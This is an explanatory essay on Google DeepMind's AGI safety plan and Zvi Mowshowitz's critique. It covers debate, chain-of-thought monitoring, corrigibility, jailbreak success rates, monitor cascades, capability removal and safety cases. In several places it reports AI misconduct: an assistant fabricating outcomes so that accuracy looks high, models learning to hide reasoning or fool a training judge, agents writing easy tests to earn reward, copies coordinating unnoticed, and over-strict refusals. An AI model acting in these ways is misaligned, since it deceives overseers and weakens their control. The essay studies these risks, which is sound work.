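*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) tested people with different levels of expertise on a hard-to-check task, building a predictive model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 11 of the 20 notebooks they submitted, the AI had made up the outcomes from the same data it then used to predict them, so its accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. A good critic could explain this basic flaw in two sentences, so debate should help most in cases like this.

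*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. For a given gap in skill, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in every game they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw got stronger. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the dispute is over how far amplified oversight will scale before it fails. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate, said in an interview summarized by Reed (2026) that AI companies' alignment plans might work but that compelling evidence was lacking for the step beyond human level.

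### Will good behavior carry over to new situations?

Even perfect oversight would cover only the situations that come up in training. Mowshowitz thought behavior in other situations would matter most and that the problem seemed mostly unsolvable. He also expected small errors in the feedback to become more dangerous as models improved. Shah and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether searching for failures ever produces a robust model, or only fixes the failures that are easiest to find.

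Experiments at Anthropic give reasons for both hope and worry. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not results on separate audits. Robust training could easily fail in the same way if the developer trains on known failures and then measures success on similar ones.

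### Readable reasoning

Oversight is easier when a model writes out its reasoning in readable form. Mowshowitz supported trying to keep reasoning readable, but he thought DeepMind overestimated how complete the written reasoning was. He also saw a conflict in the plan, because if overseers need all of a model's reasons to decide its reward, they may end up using what he calls the Most Forbidden Technique, training a model against the tools used to see its reasoning. The model could then learn to hide its reasoning, and the developer could no longer inspect it.

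*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives much the same warning. It says developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior, and that training against interpretability tools makes them untrustworthy for later checks. But it also suggests debaters could use such tools to show that an opponent is lying, which would make the tools part of training. Mowshowitz's concern is therefore fair, even though the paper acknowledges the risk. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by hiding the model's private reasoning from both the judge and the other debater, which left the judge with less to go on. By late 2026, leading models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their reasoning showed.

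### Filtering "AI doom" from the training data

Many people have written online that powerful AI will be hard to align. Shah and colleagues worry that a model trained on such text may act as the text describes, and they suggest filtering it out of the training data. They cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack rewards.

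Mowshowitz objected that filtering would leave a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, which a clever enough model would notice. He preferred a model that understood how alignment fails and could help people avoid such failures. Shah has since endorsed filtering more firmly in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he used it as an example of how researchers' views change.

*Teaching Claude Why* supports the premise that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI improved its behavior, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. These experiments added good examples without removing bad ones, so they don't settle the dispute over filtering. But they suggest that a developer could get some of the benefit of filtering without leaving a gap in what the model knows.

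### Corrigibility and limited optimization

A corrigible system lets people correct, change or stop it. Shah and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a system that also keeps people informed and in control. They hope that real corrigibility differs clearly enough from faked corrigibility for a model to learn the real kind and apply it in new situations. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that corrigibility is good, and agreed that it can conflict with autonomy, since an agent that keeps checking in with people is less useful for work it should do alone. But he noted that corrigibility does not arise by default, so developers would have to specify it as part of the goal, in a way that actually creates and preserves it.

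He was less impressed by limited optimization, which means restricting how hard a system pursues its goal or how far ahead it plans, so that it is less likely to find ways to cheat. He called this making the AI "dumber on purpose" and expected it to have large downsides and often fail. He argued that cheating can be easier than doing the task properly, as video game speedrunners often show by finding shortcuts that take less skill than playing as intended.

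Google DeepMind's researchers share Mowshowitz's doubts about making a system try less hard, which they don't expect to be worth the drawbacks. They are more hopeful about a narrower method. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training could teach it to write easy tests that its code will pass. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each step separately, based on whether an overseer approved of it, so the agent got no reward for writing easy tests when its code later passed them. This prevented cheating that took several steps to set up, but a shortcut within a single step could still earn a reward if the overseer missed it.

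## Would the safeguards hold against misuse or a misaligned system?

Even a well-trained model needs safeguards, because a malicious person may trick it into helping or steal it. Shah and colleagues begin with threat modeling, in which a developer works out who might do severe harm with an AI system and what help they would need from it. The developer then tests whether the model can give that help. This can mean asking the model questions, giving it tasks to carry out as an agent, or measuring how well people do difficult tasks with its help.

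These tests can't have an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so a developer may instead check whether the model helps one pass a written test on the subject. A model well below the danger threshold needs no special safeguards. If a model comes close, the developer adds safeguards, which include suppressing the capability itself and using AI to strengthen society's defenses, as well as weight security, refusals, monitoring and access limits.

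### How Google applies the plan

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, turns this sequence into company procedure. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The misuse levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert threshold below each critical level should warn Google that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. This version also adds "tracked" levels for some risks that are significant but less than severe.

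When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case. An internal body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk considered the update an improvement but criticized its continued reliance on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

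In making that judgment, Google may consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, they could all drift toward the standard of the least careful one.

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they resist attempts to bypass them.

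### Protecting the weights

Mowshowitz agreed that securing the model's weights has to come first. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals, so none of the other safeguards would work. The paper recommends giving staff access only when they need it, hardening the systems around the model, and eventually using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Mowshowitz especially liked the discussions of hardening and encryption, though he added that "easier said than done" applied throughout.

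Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for all its critical misuse levels. This builds on a scale from RAND, a research institute, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It argues that stronger security probably isn't worth the lost innovation, because society could respond to a theft with automated defenses. If Mowshowitz is right about stolen weights, Google is taking a large risk by relying on those defenses. Google recommends higher security for models that greatly accelerate AI research, since a thief could use one to build something more powerful.

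### Refusals that are too strict and too weak

Refusal training has to prevent harm without making the model useless. Mowshowitz thought Google was already "a bit overzealous" and treated too many requests as harmful. He also worried that the safeguards would fail to anticipate some kinds of misuse, but for now he would rather Google made that mistake a little more often, since it could adjust its rules later. Excessive strictness most affects people such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions can resemble dangerous ones.

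Mowshowitz also thought the safeguards would not stop a skilled and determined user for long. Shah and colleagues concede that training may never make a model fully resistant. They note that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers over a decade on a similar weakness in image classifiers without solving it.

Recent tests support his doubt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical weapon gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 12 tries against Google's model and in about 50 against OpenAI's.

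Those odds overstate the danger somewhat, because a company can ban an account that keeps trying, and a break in a test doesn't mean the answer would be enough to build a weapon. But the fourfold gap between the two models suggests Google could do better with refusals. A model can also refuse harmless questions while answering some dangerous ones.

### Removing dangerous capabilities

Removing a dangerous capability would be safer than teaching the model not to use it. Shah and colleagues count a capability as removed only if restoring it would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that can later be deleted, or edit the finished model. But Shah and colleagues say that full removal has remained "elusive", and they cite evidence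 that editing often hides knowledge without erasing it. Partial suppression could still help a company that keeps its model's weights secure.

Mowshowitz assumed that removal would fail on sufficiently capable models because "they'll rederive everything". In his view, even perfect removal would fail once a model could work out the missing facts from the knowledge it retained. The paper's evidence doesn't test this claim, since it concerns knowledge that was still in the model. A model that could rederive the facts could meet the paper's standard and remain dangerous, because creating the capability would itself have become easy. This seems more likely for software, where a model can test ideas on a computer, than for biology, where some facts come only from laboratory work.

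Google does not seem to be relying on capability removal either. The examples of misuse safeguards in its 2026 framework include refusal training, monitoring, user verification and bug bounties, but not removal.

### Monitoring and restricted access

To catch misuse that gets past the model's refusals, Shah and colleagues propose screening all requests with automated checks that use little compute and passing uncertain cases to larger models or to people. When the monitor detects an attempt at misuse, the company can end the conversation, prompt the model to refuse, or hand the request to a weaker model. Mowshowitz found the paper too optimistic about misuse safeguards in general, but he did not single out monitoring.

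Mowshowitz was harsher about trying to keep malicious people away from the model, which he thought had little chance of working. The paper suggests checking users' identities and purposes, much as banks do, then watching whether their activity matches what they said. Its own example from finance shows how hard this is. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers split them into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and the government eventually made that a crime.

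The most prominent test of restricted access came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organizations used the model to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing.

The restriction gave defenders about two months' head start before Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, one of the responses the 2025 paper had suggested.

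Mowshowitz's doubts apply mainly to screening millions of customers, which is much harder than choosing a few trusted organizations. Limiting access to a short list of users can give defenders time, which helps if they use it to fix flaws. Google first showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. But a limited release can mean less testing, because Google allows itself to skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

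### Strengthening society's defenses

Both restricted releases resemble the last measure in the misuse plan, which uses AI to make attacks harder even for someone who has a dangerous model. Shah and colleagues suggest helping power companies fix their software, monitoring wastewater for signs of a new pandemic, and building tools against scams. Mowshowitz thought that hardening everyone's defenses against cyberattacks was a plausible extra layer because the proposal came from Google, which can update much of the world's software directly, and he praised the company for trying. Biology has nothing comparable, and the paper describes defense there as especially difficult.

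### If the model itself is the threat

If alignment training fails, the plan relies on narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Mowshowitz supported this as an added layer but expected it to fail against superintelligence, where people would need it most. He thought copies of a sufficiently capable model could coordinate without people noticing. He also worried that overly aggressive controls could make the problem harder, because AI systems take their whole situation into account.

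The paper leaves superintelligence for later, so that objection mostly concerns systems outside the plan. For systems within the plan, Mowshowitz objected that a judge that missed misalignment during training would probably miss it in use too, and that the model may have learned to fool that judge in particular. Shah and colleagues would ideally use a monitor whose errors are unrelated to the training judge's, but Mowshowitz thought this would be very hard to build.

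He did see one advantage for a judge at this stage, which is that it can refer uncertain cases for help. Even a weak judge might flag something suspicious, if people can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch nine harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

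The paper proposes passing suspicious cases to a stronger, more expensive monitor. In the same invented example, if this monitor has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch about eight of the ten harmful actions. People could review that many cases. But two monitors built from similar models will often make the same mistakes, and then the second check helps much less.

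A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't catch everything, since one confirmed act of sabotage would give the developer reason not to trust any copy of the model. This helps only if the model tries something minor before something catastrophic.

In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still described the company's approach to misalignment risk as exploratory. The 2026 framework is more definite, setting a tracked level for models that are aware enough of their situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and adds safeguards if necessary. One such safeguard is monitoring the model's written reasoning, which becomes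 less reliable as models get better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Mowshowitz loved the idea of safety cases for AGI but had "no idea how to actually create one". Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. One is an inability case, which is an argument that the model cannot do the harm, whatever a user asks. Only this kind suits a model with downloadable weights, because users can strip out the model's safeguards. Mowshowitz presumed that Google relied on an inability case for Gemma, its family of open models.

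In a red-teaming case, the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous capability and argues that the safeguards will keep people from using it. The evidence comes from testers who try to break the safeguards. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the developer gives the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. DeepMind says researchers still need better ways to relate the difficulty of breaking a safeguard to the overall risk.

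For misalignment, a developer can make an inability case by arguing that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In a supervision case, the developer argues that it would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. In an incentives case, the developer argues that training rewarded the intended goal and so should have produced a model that pursues it. For an understanding case, the developer would analyze the model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe without checking each one.

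For now, Mowshowitz would accept only a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm, and he expected even that argument to weaken over time. He found supervision persuasive only if the supervisor was far more capable than the model, and then the supervisor would need its own safety case. He responded "good luck" to the case based on understanding the model, and called the incentives argument "essentially wishful thinking" for highly capable models because developers don't know whether a model has learned the goal they intended.

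The authors share many of these doubts. They say that arguing a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm suits current models but may soon stop applying. They also say it is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations, and that a safety case based on understanding the model is far off. They disagree with Mowshowitz mainly about supervision, and think control evaluations could support a safety case that relies on it. In these evaluations, testers prompt or retrain a model to attempt a safe stand-in for real harm and see how far it gets.

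Mowshowitz thought these evaluations were well worth running. He also praised the paper's alignment stress tests, in which a team tries to show that one of the plan's assumptions is false. He expected these tests to miss more dangers over time but thought they were very good at exposing methods that won't work. They are therefore more useful for rejecting a safety case than for proving one, since a failed attempt may only mean that the testers weren't good enough.

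Inability cases have a similar weakness, because they depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Mowshowitz worried that testers would not give a model the right scaffolding, meaning the tools and software that help it act. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with such techniques. Google now tries to test its models with the scaffolding and computing power that others are likely to use.

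In 2026, developers still relied where they could on the argument that a model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels is acceptable without a safety case. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. In cybersecurity, the argument was becoming harder to make. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what it could do, and when the company released Fable 5 to the public two months later, it relied on safeguards of the kind that Mowshowitz had not been ready to accept as proof.
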